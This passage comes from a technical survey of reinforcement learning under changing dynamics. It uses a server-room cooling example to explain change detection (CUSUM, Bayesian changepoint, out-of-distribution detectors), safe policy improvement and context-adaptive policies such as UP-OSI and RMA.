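| Wei and colleagues | rewards, constraints, dynamics | a policy that beats the requirement in every episode; very large M | zero | yes |
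| Stradi and colleagues | rewards, constraints | fixed dynamics | √M + C | only within an episode |

Even strong violation is a count over whole episodes, so a ten-minute excursion can still fit within the budget. All three algorithms also choose their actions in each episode using only what they learned in earlier ones, so an excursion may be over before they learn anything from it. The theorems limit how often a learner repeats its mistakes, but they give no safety guarantee for the first 7.5 minutes.

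### Probing for a change

A learner that restarts after a change must first detect the change, but a good learner can struggle to do this because it rarely repeats actions that once looked poor. In the room, a policy that always holds u = 0.5 never tests whether the unit can still deliver full power. If a worn compressor caps u at 0.6, the readings look normal until the servers produce more heat. If the heat load reaches 1.3 °C a minute, the unit can remove only 1.2 °C a minute, so the room warms.

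*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) deals with this through a wrapper around an ordinary learning algorithm. At regular intervals, the wrapper suspends the learner for one episode and picks actions uniformly at random, so that every action gets tried occasionally. It uses the results only to test whether rewards or transitions have shifted, never to train the learner. When a test indicates a shift, the wrapper restarts the learner from scratch and clears its records.

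The proof requires that random actions reach every state often enough and that changes come far enough apart. Under these conditions, regret grows as √(S·A·H³·N·M), up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of changes. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. They tested DARLING on ten simulated problems of 50,000 episodes each, with an average of up to 659 changes, and it collected more reward than every other method tested. Most of these tests violated the proof's assumptions, which suggests that DARLING can work well even when those assumptions don't hold.

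They also examined MASTER, until then the leading method that needs no advance knowledge of the changes. They reported an error in its proof that they could not repair, and calculated that its detector could not raise an alarm in their tabular problems before about 1.4 × 10^19 episodes.

DARLING has no safety constraint, and random actions control a cooling unit poorly. If the unit is set to off or full with equal probability each minute, the temperature in a healthy room rises or falls by 1 °C at random. Starting from 24 °C, it leaves the band after 28 minutes on average, but a probing episode lasts 1,000 minutes. The scheduled restarts of Ding and Lavaei carry the same risk, because each restart resets the policy to uniformly random actions.

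Probing less often reduces the harm but delays detection. For the crude room, the formula for the probing rate gives one probing episode in 371, or one every eight and a half months, at the start of a 50,000-episode run. The probes alone would put at most 0.27% of runs outside the band. This would meet a 1% limit on the share of failed runs but break any hard limit. DARLING ignores data from ordinary episodes when it looks for changes, so it could not detect even an obvious chiller fault before the next probe.

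A designer who knows the physics can often probe more safely. Suppose the room is warming by 0.4 °C a minute at u = 0.5. Either k has fallen to 1.2 or the heat load has risen to 1.4, and the readings so far fit both explanations. At full power, the room would cool by 0.2 °C a minute in the first case and by 0.6 in the second, so the safe action also reveals which change occurred. But testing full cooling at 26 °C reveals little about how the unit behaves at other settings, and DARLING's guarantee depends on covering every combination. Probing only with safe actions can miss a change that shows up only under other actions.

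### Improving on a policy that is already safe

Another approach is to keep a trusted policy in charge and replace it only on strong evidence. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) defines safety as a probability of, say, 95% that a new policy will perform at least as well as the trusted one in a specified future episode.

The SPIN algorithm splits past data into two parts and uses the first to search for a promising candidate policy. It estimates how the candidate would have done in each past episode by giving more weight to recorded actions that the candidate would have favoured. It then fits a curve to these estimates and extends it to forecast future performance. SPIN uses the second part of the data for an independent test, and adopts the candidate only if a pessimistic forecast of its performance exceeds an optimistic forecast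 for the trusted policy.

The forecast works only if performance changes smoothly. If a system can change arbitrarily, past episodes carry no information about the next one. Limiting the change in the dynamics turns out to be too weak a remedy. Chandak and colleagues show that if the transition probabilities move by at most e between episodes, with rewards between −1 and 1, performance can move by

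γ·e / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this comes to 99, on a scale that runs only from −100 to 100. They therefore assume directly that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. They say this assumption fails when a robot is physically damaged or its sensors are upgraded, which are cases similar to the chiller fault and the Fahrenheit feed.

SPIN helps when change is gradual. In a simulated recommender system with shifting user interests, Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar safety test that assumed a fixed environment. The table gives the share of cases in which the algorithm did worse than the trusted policy, against a target of 5%.

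| Speed of change | SPIN | Test that assumes no change | No safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no change failed most often when change was slow, because the data still looked clean and the test overstated the confidence with which new policies could be adopted. When change was fast, the data were so noisy that the test rarely found enough evidence to replace the trusted policy. Dust building up slowly on a heat exchanger could cause the same error in a controller.

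This kind of safety is also relative to the trusted policy. After k falls to 1.2, the policy with a gain of 0.1 settles at 27.3 °C. If that is the trusted policy, a replacement that settles at 27.2 °C counts as an improvement even though the room is still too warm.

### Required and achievable adaptation

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* proposes a test of whether a coming change is too fast for the learner. A neural network summarises recent transitions as a point in an abstract space, which stands for the current context. A second network forecasts where that point will be a short time later. The distance between the two points is the adaptation required, A. The adaptation achievable, C, comes from training: it is a high quantile of the past shifts after which the learner kept its violation rate below a tolerated level. The criterion is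 the ratio

ρ = A / C,

with a tiny constant added to C to avoid division by zero. When ρ exceeds 1, the method tightens its limit on predicted risk in proportion to the excess and replaces actions that break the new limit. It can also subtract a penalty from the reward during learning.

In the experiments, a simulated car merges onto a motorway while the density, speed and aggressiveness of the traffic switch between regimes. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps, averaged over ten training runs of 20,000 steps.

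| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000–5,000 after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90 | 8.40 | 6.98 |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60 | 4.15 | 5.98 |
| Action filter only | 5.10 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| Both | 4.40 | 5.35 | 4.02 |

The full method cut early violations by 36%, but its confidence interval on that measure overlaps with that of the action filter alone. The filter alone did better on the other two measures, so adding the penalty to it may have made the worst stretches worse. The experiments also lack a full account of driving performance, so it is unclear whether the car became safer at merging or just more hesitant.

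A deeper problem is that these figures do not isolate recovery from a single change in traffic regime, as the paper acknowledges. In the main test, the regime has a 50% chance of switching at every step, so a 1,000-step window contains about 500 further switches. Without any safety mechanism, the early and late rates are almost identical, as expected if both windows mostly reflect the average. The switches also come at random and without warning, so a forecast can hardly improve on the long-run average of the regimes.

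The rows for the penalty alone and the filter alone also conflict with the paper's definitions. In both, the violation rate is lower for the worst 1,000 steps of a run than for the average of its 1,000-step windows, which is impossible. Unless the measures came from different data or settings, at least one of the columns is wrong.

The criterion handles sudden faults poorly because ρ is close to zero just before the fault and returns to zero once the readings reflect the new regime. Just before a compressor trips, nothing in the data indicates a change, so the forecast matches the present. After the readings catch up, the two match again, even if the policy has not yet adapted. The method is better suited to changes that build up over time.

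C is also hard to know in advance because the calibration uses only shifts that ended well. Suppose k fell by 0.2 in ten trials and the learner recovered every time, by 0.6 in ten trials with five recoveries, and by 0.8 in ten trials with one. The 90th percentile of the successful shifts is 0.6, so the method would treat a fall of 0.6 as manageable even though half of the trials with that fall went badly. The size of a shift can also be misleading. A fall from 2.0 to 1.2 is as large as a fall from 1.6 to 0.8, but a policy can hold the band only after the first. The same fault also leaves 7.5 minutes at 24 °C but 2.5 minutes at 26 °C, and no distance between contexts can express that difference.

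For faults that engineers can list beforehand, a ratio of times avoids some of these problems:

( detection delay + response time ) / ( margin / drift ).

Engineers can calculate the denominator from physics and estimate the numerator from fault drills in a simulator, including drills the controller fails. If the controller needs four minutes to detect the fall to k = 1.2 and two more to bring the cooling to full power, these six minutes give a ratio of 0.8 for a room at 24 °C and 2.4 for a room at 26 °C.

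## How can a controller tell that the system or its inputs have changed?

The chiller fault leaves 7.5 minutes to respond when the room is at 24 °C, and detection uses part of that time. How long detection takes depends on which quantity the detector tests and how much that quantity varies when nothing is wrong.

### Comparing readings with a prediction

A model of the healthy system can predict each reading one step ahead. In the server room, the model is the equation itself: given the current temperature T and cooling setting u, the next reading should be T + 1.0 − 2.0·u. The *prediction error* is the actual reading minus this prediction. In a healthy room, the errors scatter around zero. After k falls from 2.0 to 1.2, they average

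(2.0 − 1.2)·u = 0.8·u,

which is 0.4 °C a minute with u held at 0.5.

The prediction error can reveal a fault that feedback masks. When the policy responds to the weaker chiller by cooling harder, the temperature rises more slowly but the prediction error grows, reaching 0.67 °C a minute at u = 0.833. At u = 0 the error disappears, because the chiller's strength has no effect while it is off.

A single error of 0.4 °C is weak evidence of a fault if errors of that size are common. Suppose small disturbances, such as people opening doors, cause errors that are independent from minute to minute and have a standard deviation of 0.4 °C. The fault then shifts the average error by one standard deviation, so a detector has to combine several readings to find it.

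### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and is still a standard way to do this. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, builds it up from a plain running total of the errors. A plain total wanders further and further from zero even when nothing is wrong, so the test makes two corrections. It subtracts a small *reference value* q from every error, which pulls the total down in normal operation, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. With z(n) for the nth error in standard deviations, the sum is

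S(n) = max( 0, S(n−1) + z(n) − q ),

and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h. The best choice of q is half the shift that the designer wants to detect, so q = 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. A second sum with the signs reversed detects shifts in the other direction.

The table shows an invented run with q = 0.5 and h = 4. The chiller fault begins at minute 0, when the room is at 24 °C, and u stays at 0.5.

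| Minute | Prediction error (°C) | Error in standard deviations | Running sum S | Room temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 25.8 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 25.7 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1.75 | 3.00 | 26.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 26.9 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 4.75 | 27.5 |

The alarm comes at minute 8, when the room is already too warm. This is a typical result. An approximation that Bourazas gives for the average number of readings before an alarm can be written as

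( e^(−2·d·b) + 2·d·b − 1 ) / ( 2·d² ),

where d is the shift minus q, and b is h + 1.166. For a shift of one standard deviation it gives 8.3 readings, which is too late for a budget of 7.5 minutes. If the noise is only 0.2 °C, the same fault is a shift of two standard deviations, and the average delay falls to 3.2 readings. That leaves a little over four minutes to respond from 24 °C, but the room at 26 °C has only 2.5 minutes in total.

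The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* has a table of run lengths for h = 5 that can be used to check the formula. Each figure below is the average number of readings until an alarm, for tests that detect shifts in either direction. The last column is for a simpler test that raises an alarm when any single error exceeds three standard deviations.

| Lasting shift in the error | CUSUM, h = 4 (formula) | CUSUM, h = 5 (formula) | CUSUM, h = 5 (published) | Single-reading test (published) |
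|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 169 | 469 | 465 | 370 |
| 1 standard deviation | 8.3 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 standard deviations | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |

The formula agrees with the values in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* to within about 3%, so the delays for h = 4 should also be close. The single-reading test is much slower than CUSUM for small shifts and faster only for large ones. For a shift of three standard deviations, it needs 2.0 readings on average, compared with 2.6 for CUSUM with h = 5.

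The main problem with a threshold of 4 is false alarms, which would occur every 169 readings, or more than eight times a day at one reading a minute. A test for warming alone would have one every 338 readings, which is consistent with the 300 to 370 that Bourazas tabulates for thresholds on either side of 4. Raising the warming test's threshold to 7.4 would reduce its false alarms to about one a week. The average detection delay would then be 5.5 minutes with noise of 0.2 °C and 15 minutes with noise of 0.4 °C.

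Bourazas cites a proof that, for a given interval between false alarms, no other test detects a shift of the chosen size faster on average than CUSUM with q set to half that shift. A different test would therefore do little to shorten the 8.3-minute delay at the higher noise level, which is a limit set by the data. To detect the shift sooner, the operator must accept more false alarms or get better information, for example from more frequent readings, additional sensors or a model that accounts for the disturbances.

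The proof and the tables assume independent errors, but real errors often come in runs. If the computing load rises for half an hour, the model underpredicts the temperature every minute of that time. In Bourazas's example, a test designed for a false alarm every 200 readings has one every 38 when half of each error carries over into the next. The usual remedy is to model the pattern and run the test on what remains. In the server room, including the servers' measured power use in the prediction would account for much of this pattern.

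CUSUM can also start in a more sensitive state after a repair, in case the repair didn't work. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, with h = 5, starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero reduces the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35. The interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### A belief about the time since the last change

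CUSUM raises an alarm and gives a rough estimate that the change began just after the sum was last zero. *Bayesian online change-point detection* instead maintains a probability for each possible number of readings since the last change.

Let w(ℓ) be the probability that the current regime has lasted for ℓ readings, and λ the assumed probability of a change before any given reading. When a new reading arrives, the method computes

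new w(ℓ+1) = (1 − λ) · old w(ℓ) · f(ℓ)

new w(1) = λ · f(0)

and scales the results so that they add up to 1. Here f(ℓ) is the probability of the new reading according to a model fitted to the previous ℓ readings only, and f(0) is its probability in a regime that has only just begun. While the system is stable, models fitted to a long history predict well and long regimes keep most of the probability. After a change those models predict badly, and the probability moves to small values of ℓ.

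A simplified case shows how quickly the probability of a fault can rise. Suppose the only possible change is the fall to k = 1.2, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each minute, and the noise is 0.2 °C. An error of exactly 0.4 °C is 7.4 times as likely with the fault as without it. After five such errors in a row, there is a 62% chance that the fault began five readings ago, an 8% chance that it began four readings ago and a 28% chance that there is no fault. After a sixth, the total probability of a fault is 95%. With noise of 0.4 °C, each error is only 1.6 times as likely with the fault, and the probability of a fault doesn't pass 50% until the 17th reading.

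With the lower noise, CUSUM with a threshold of 7.4 would also raise its alarm at the fifth of those errors, so neither method is much faster here. After the alarm, if the Bayesian method's extra output indicates that the fault probably began five minutes ago, the controller can estimate the new k from those five minutes and ignore older data. But the Bayesian method requires the designer to specify how often changes occur and what new regimes may look like. The full method, which must also infer the size of the change, will usually need more readings than this simplified one. It also has to track one more possible value of ℓ with every reading, so practical versions drop the improbable ones.

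### Judging whether an observation looks unusual

*Out-of-distribution detectors* test whether data resemble those from normal operation. Many evaluate each observation separately. A density-based detector, for example, estimates how common each combination of readings was during normal operation and gives rare combinations a high score. In the server room, it would detect the Fahrenheit feed immediately, because 75.2 is far outside the recorded range. It would be slow to detect the chiller fault, because temperatures between 24 and 27 °C all occurred during normal operation.

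*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on nine faults in a simulated spacecraft that must land on the Moon. The fixed policy receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. The detectors learn from 30 healthy flights of up to 500 steps. Each fault is then tested on 20 flights and begins at step 166. Five faults alter only the recordings of healthy flights. The other four, listed last in the table below, act during the flight, so the policy responds to them.

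The score is the probability that a time step after the fault gets a higher anomaly score than the same time step in a healthy flight. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each delay is the average number of steps before an alarm, and a delay of 334 means the alarm never went off.

| Fault | What changes | Best detector and score | Its delay | Shortest delay of any detector, with that detector's score |
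|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | random errors in all readings | window statistics, 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 (0.999) |
| Dropped readings | readings become zero at random | window statistics, 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 (0.998) |
| Broken correlations | some readings are shuffled in time | window statistics, 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.999) |
| Regime switch | all readings are displaced and vary more | density, 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.981) |
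| Delayed readings | readings are up to ten steps old | transition model, 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 (0.533) |
| Stuck actuator | the engines tend to repeat an old command | density, 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 (0.889) |
| Scaled dynamics | every movement is larger | transition model, 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 (0.899) |
| Action-dependent dynamics | movement is larger only when the main engine fires | transition model, 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 (0.470) |
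| Gradual drift | movements grow over 200 steps | transition model, 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 (0.799) |

The window-statistics detector summarises the last few steps with statistics such as their average and spread. The transition model is a group of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action, so it generalises the prediction-error test used in the room.

The near-perfect score for the regime switch is weak evidence about detecting regime changes as defined here. Mittag and colleagues create this fault by shifting the recorded readings by up to two standard deviations and increasing their spread, without re-running the physics or letting the policy react. The new readings lie largely outside the healthy range, which is what a density-based detector tests for. A real change in dynamics alters how the system moves, and its readings may stay in the healthy range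 for some time. The scaled dynamics are a better test, and there the score depends heavily on the size of the change. It was 0.927 when movements were 2.2 times their normal size, 0.714 at 1.3 times and 0.608 at 1.15 times.

The action-dependent fault is closest to the weak chiller, whose weakness also shows only when it is running. Even the best detector did barely better than chance on the action-dependent fault. Delayed readings were hard to detect for a similar reason. Each old reading is normal by itself and wrong only in relation to the actions taken since it was recorded.

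In Mittag and colleagues' results, CUSUM had the lowest average score of the eight detectors, 0.495, and it didn't lead on drift either. They had expected it to suit gradual drift, and Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts as the main use of the method. Early in a drift, each error is too small to stand out, but the errors point in the same direction and accumulate. A likely reason for the poor results is that speed, height and tilt change throughout a healthy landing, so a sum of deviations from a fixed average can grow without any fault. On healthy flights, CUSUM gave later steps higher scores than earlier ones 64% of the time. Running CUSUM on the errors of a good transition model should avoid much of this, provided those errors average zero in healthy operation.

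This time trend can make a poor detector look excellent. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measures how fast nearby trajectories move apart. It scored 0.901 when they compared steps after the fault with steps before it, but only 0.539 when they compared steps after the fault with the same time steps in healthy flights.

The transition model had the best average score, 0.874, but the slowest alarms, because its threshold was the highest error seen in healthy validation data. When the dynamics were scaled, it took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while window statistics took 27 with a slightly lower score. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. All these results come from one simulated task and one policy, and no controller acted on the alarms.

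### Learning from whole episodes

Some detectors compare entire episodes, so they suit slow changes and repeated tasks but are far too slow for the minutes after a fault. Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, treat an agent's path through a 5 × 5 maze as a string of symbols. They count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each path into the ideal one, or use one of nine related measures. They then test whether the average has changed between two sets of 1,000 episodes.

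With the policy fixed and the transition probabilities changed at random, each of the ten measures detected between five and eight of the eight changes. None gave a false alarm in ten tests without a change, but ten tests are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a method with a 5% rate would pass all ten about 60% of the time. The average distance didn't rise steadily with the size of the change, so the test can indicate that something changed but not by how much.

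Lee and Shim also tried the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They raised gravity in small steps, trained a new network at each step, and compared the behaviour of successive networks. Two networks can behave differently even when trained under the same gravity, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gravity on a fixed policy.

A detector can itself become outdated after a change. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) study monitors for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. The monitor uses the internal signals of the policy's network to estimate the risk that the current attempt will fail. Their method refits only the monitor's last layer after each attempt, based solely on whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

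Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms, with unannounced switches to a different task or policy version. After a switch, a frozen monitor gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 53.6% of the time, which is close to chance. A monitor that kept learning did so 65.6% of the time, compared with 61.3% for one that retrained from scratch at the exact moment of the switch. In simulation, they found an improvement of 2 to 5 percentage points on four of five test suites.

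Learning did not help immediately after a change. In the first ten runs after a switch, the learning monitor and the frozen one both scored 53%. In runs 21 to 30, the learning monitor reached 71% and the frozen one 51%. The learning monitor did worse on the first real task, before any switch, scoring 56% against the frozen one's 62%. Nobody has yet run the method live on a robot, and it needs a correct record of success or failure after every attempt. In a server room, a failure would be an excursion, so the monitor would need several excursions to learn from.

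Jadhav and colleagues adjust their monitor's alarm threshold only after successful runs, since an alarm during a failure isn't false. They aim for false alarms on 10% of successful runs. In simulation, this method kept the false-alarm rate at 8–9% overall, but the rate rose to 19–37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. On one suite, the monitor flagged 94% of failures when they adjusted the threshold only after successes, but only 29% when they adjusted it after every run.

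### Has the system changed, or only the readings?

An alarm doesn't identify its cause. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the density-based detector was best at detecting a stuck actuator, but only because the fault pushed the spacecraft into unusual states. Mittag and colleagues warn against treating detection as diagnosis. CUSUM has the same limitation, since a noisier sensor can set off the same alarm as a warming room. Bourazas shows that a test with an average of 200 readings between false alarms goes off after about 15 if the noise doubles while the average error stays at zero.

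The size of a jump is the easiest clue. No fault in the chiller can raise the temperature from 24 to 75.2 in one minute or suddenly shift it by −4 °C, so the feed must have changed. Perfectly constant readings are also suspicious, because small disturbances should always move them a little. CUSUM never detects a sensor frozen at 24 with u at 0.5, because the prediction error is exactly zero.

The cause of a slow change is harder to identify. If the reading rises by 0.4 °C a minute at u = 0.5, the chiller may have weakened, the heat load may have risen, or the thermometer may be drifting while the room stays at 24 °C. The table shows what to expect in each case.

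| Explanation | Change in reading at u = 1 (°C/min) | Second thermometer at u = 0.5 | Heat from servers (°C/min) | Heat removed at u = 0.5 (°C/min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller has weakened to k = 1.2 | −0.2 | rises | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Heat load has risen to 1.4 | −0.6 | rises | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Thermometer drifts upwards | −0.6 | steady | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The test action described earlier, a short period of full cooling, distinguishes the weak chiller from the other two explanations. With noise of 0.2 °C, three minutes are enough to choose correctly between −0.2 and −0.6 about 96% of the time. With noise of 0.4 °C, 95% accuracy takes 11 minutes. An 11-minute test would be unsafe if the thermometer were at fault, because the real temperature would fall from 24 to 13 °C. A test action has to be safe under every explanation that is still possible, including sensor faults.

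No test action can distinguish the higher heat load from the drifting thermometer, because both make the reading change by 1.4 − 2.0·u each minute at any cooling setting u. A second thermometer resolves this because its reading rises only if the room is warming. If two thermometers disagree, the controller can't tell which is wrong, but with three it can take a majority vote. Redundant sensors help only if they fail independently. If all three readings pass through the same gateway, a change to Fahrenheit affects them all and they still agree, so one thermometer should reach the controller by a different route.

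A conservation check does a similar job with different instruments. The heat from the servers minus the heat the cooling unit removes must equal the heat that warms the room. A power meter gives the first quantity, and the flow and temperatures of the air through the cooling unit give the second. If the servers add 1.0 °C a minute and the unit removes 0.6, a rise of 0.4 agrees with the measurements and suggests that the chiller is the cause. If the unit removes 1.0 and the room still warms, either an instrument is wrong or heat is entering from an unmeasured source.

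Without independent measurements, a controller cannot distinguish some changes in the system from changes in the readings. After the switch to Fahrenheit, the reading changes by 1.8·(1.0 − 2.0·u) = 1.8 − 3.6·u each minute. A Celsius thermometer in a room with a heat load of 1.8 and a chiller of strength 3.6 would show the same changes at every cooling setting. The initial jump in the reading reveals the unit change, but a detector that starts after the jump needs other evidence, such as the power meter or checks on the format of the feed. Two simultaneous faults can also cancel out in the reading. If the thermometer drifts down by 0.4 °C a minute while the weakened chiller lets the room warm by 0.4 °C a minute at u = 0.5, the reading stays constant on average.

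A controller that can't identify the cause of a change can still choose an action that is tolerable under each likely explanation. Suppose the room is at 24 °C and a test has ruled out the chiller as the cause. If the heat load has risen to 1.4, leaving u at 0.5 takes the room to 27 °C in 7.5 minutes. If the thermometer is drifting, full cooling takes the room to 18 °C in 6 minutes. Setting u to 0.63 keeps the room in the band for more than 20 minutes in both cases, which gives someone time to check the temperature with another thermometer.

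## Can a policy trained in advance cope without further learning?

An engineer with the room's equation can calculate a cautious setting such as u = 0.63 by hand. Training can build similar caution into a policy in advance, or prepare it to respond differently in each regime. The approaches in this section all keep the policy network's weights fixed after deployment. This avoids the risks of further training on a damaged machine, but designers have to anticipate, at least roughly, what may change.

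### Training for the worst case

*Robust training* replaces the single dynamics p of the ordinary model with a set U of dynamics that the designer considers possible. It looks for the policy that does best under the worst member of the set:

max over π of min over p in U of E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ].

Suppose the set for the server room contains two faults, a cooling unit that stops and one that sticks at full power, and the score is the number of minutes before the room leaves the band. From 24 °C, the room has three minutes if the cooling stops and six if it sticks, so the worst case is three. From 22 °C, it has five and four minutes, so the worst case is four. The max-min choice is to hold 22.5 °C, which gives 4.5 minutes under either fault.

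A colder room also takes longer to overheat if the chiller weakens. After k falls to 1.2 with u left at 0.5, a room held at 22 °C takes 12.5 minutes to reach 27 °C, compared with 7.5 minutes from 24 °C. If the policy with a gain of 0.1 aims for 22 °C, the room settles at 25.3 °C after this fault instead of 27.3 °C, and never gets too warm.

This margin requires extra cooling even when nothing breaks. In the simplified room, u = 0.5 holds any temperature, so only the initial drop from 24 to 22 °C takes extra cooling, equal to one minute at full power. A real room uses extra energy continuously, because colder intake air takes more energy to supply.

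A single extreme case can also dominate the result. Suppose the set contains only weakened chillers, down to k = 0.8. No policy can hold the band at k = 0.8, so the best one delays leaving it for as long as possible by keeping the room at 18 °C, the cold edge of the band. From there the room stays within the band for 45 minutes at full power, but the policy has to keep it at 18 °C all year in case the fault occurs. Zhang and Zheng (2026), in the May version of *BAPR*, make the related criticism that a fixed set makes a policy too cautious while the regime is stable and well understood, and possibly not cautious enough just after a change.

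### Training on many simulated systems

*Domain randomisation* draws new physical parameters, such as mass, friction or chiller strength, for each simulated training run and maximises the average reward across all runs. The designer hopes the real system will resemble one of the simulated ones. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a new context may then appear as another variation of those in training.

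Averaging makes the policy less cautious than max-min training does, but it can hide a rare failure, just as a budget averaged over runs can. If 1% of training runs have k = 1.2 and the rest have a healthy chiller, the policy with a gain of 0.1 meets an average budget of 10 minutes, despite spending 982 minutes outside the band in each faulty run. Max-min training would count all 982 minutes. The designer can give faults more weight by simulating them more often, but the result then depends on a chosen frequency that may not match how often chillers fail.

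A policy that responds only to the current reading must use the same rule in every regime. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as an average policy that is generally not optimal for any specific task. The problem is worst when two regimes need opposite actions. Suppose a technician may have fitted the cooling valve backwards, so that a command of u delivers 1 − u. If a rule increases cooling with the normal valve as the room warms, it reduces cooling with the reversed one. Training on equal numbers of both valves pushes the policy towards u = 0.5 at every temperature, a constant command that ignores the reading.

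### Estimating the regime from recent transitions

A policy can avoid this compromise if it receives an estimate of the current context as an extra input. In the room, each transition gives an estimate of the chiller's strength:

estimated k = (1.0 − change in temperature) / u.

A policy prepared for different values of k could then use

u = 1/(estimated k) + 0.1·(T − 24).

When k falls to 1.2, the room warms by 0.4 °C in the first minute. The estimate becomes 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and with this new input the unchanged formula raises the cooling to 0.87. The room returns to 24 °C without passing 24.4 °C.

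Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, built a neural version of this called UP-OSI. Its universal policy takes the system's state and physical parameters as inputs. The simulator supplies the true parameters during training, and a second network learns to estimate them from the last three time steps. At first the policy did much worse with estimated parameters than with true ones. The estimator had been trained only on runs in which the policy received correct values, so a wrong estimate led to movements the estimator had not seen, which caused further errors. Yu and colleagues added runs in which the policy used the estimates, and after a few rounds of retraining it performed almost as well as with true parameters.

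They also tested a sudden change in friction. A simulated one-legged robot hopped along a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9, except for a ten-metre stretch where it differed. UP-OSI did about as well as the same policy given the true friction value, and sometimes better. With the friction input fixed at 0.9, the policy did worse. Neither network had trained on runs in which friction changed partway through. However, training covered friction from 0.3 to 1.0, and the universal policy performed well only from about 0.6 upwards. A policy can therefore handle a narrower range of conditions than it was trained on.

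*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to a real four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. The policy receives eight numbers that summarise how 17 physical properties, such as payload and friction, should affect the robot's movement. A second network estimates these numbers ten times a second from the last half second of states and actions, while the policy acts 100 times a second. Both networks are trained in simulation, and their weights don't change once they are running on the robot.

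The eight numbers only need to lead to the right action, even if they don't identify the cause of a change. In the room example, if the heat load rises from 1.0 to 1.4 while the chiller stays healthy, the formula for k wrongly indicates that the chiller has weakened. The controller still raises the cooling until u reaches 0.7, the level the extra heat requires, and the room returns to 24 °C.

An estimator needs enough history to average out noise, but old readings slow its response to a change. If the room's temperature readings have noise of 0.2 °C, an estimate of k from one minute at u = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.4. Averaging ten such estimates cuts this to 0.13. But after the fault, the ten-minute average takes ten minutes to fall to 1.2, and the room peaks at 25.5 °C even with noise-free readings. *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* (Luo,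 Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a method called ESCP, which discards old history and trains the context estimate to settle quickly and stay stable within each regime. In a grid world, ESCP adapted ten times faster than earlier methods. In simulated locomotion, it also adapted faster, and its reward matched or exceeded theirs, including after changes to parameter values outside the training range.

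More recent methods don't need correct labels for the physical parameters. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, train an encoder to summarise recent experience in whatever form best predicts the next state. When conditions went beyond the training range, their method did better than methods that ignored context, and often better than methods given the true context. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* trains its context estimate partly by predicting which action led from one state to the next. A general-purpose controller failed when trained across different environments without this estimate, but adding it restored the controller's performance, which improved as the number of training environments grew.

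Such estimates help only if the policy can use them. *Before We Adapt* (2026) finds that how well a policy can be reused under changed physics depends strongly on whether the network's internal representation preserves the behaviour common to the different conditions.

A controller can also recover too late to stay within a safety limit. *Online Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Echo State Networks for Non-Stationary Dynamics* (2026) tested a tenfold increase in friction during a simulated run. A policy trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm) failed immediately, while the adaptive method recovered within a few dozen steps. In a room with one decision a minute, even 24 steps would take 24 minutes, more than three times the 7.5 minutes available. The adaptive method is also not fully fixed after deployment, because it keeps updating the output weights of its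 estimator.

### A classical controller beneath a frozen policy

Control engineers have worked on changing dynamics since the 1960s. One of their methods, *model-reference adaptive control*, can operate between a learned policy and the machine. It compares the machine's response with that of a reference model and adjusts a few controller settings until the two agree, while the policy's weights stay fixed.

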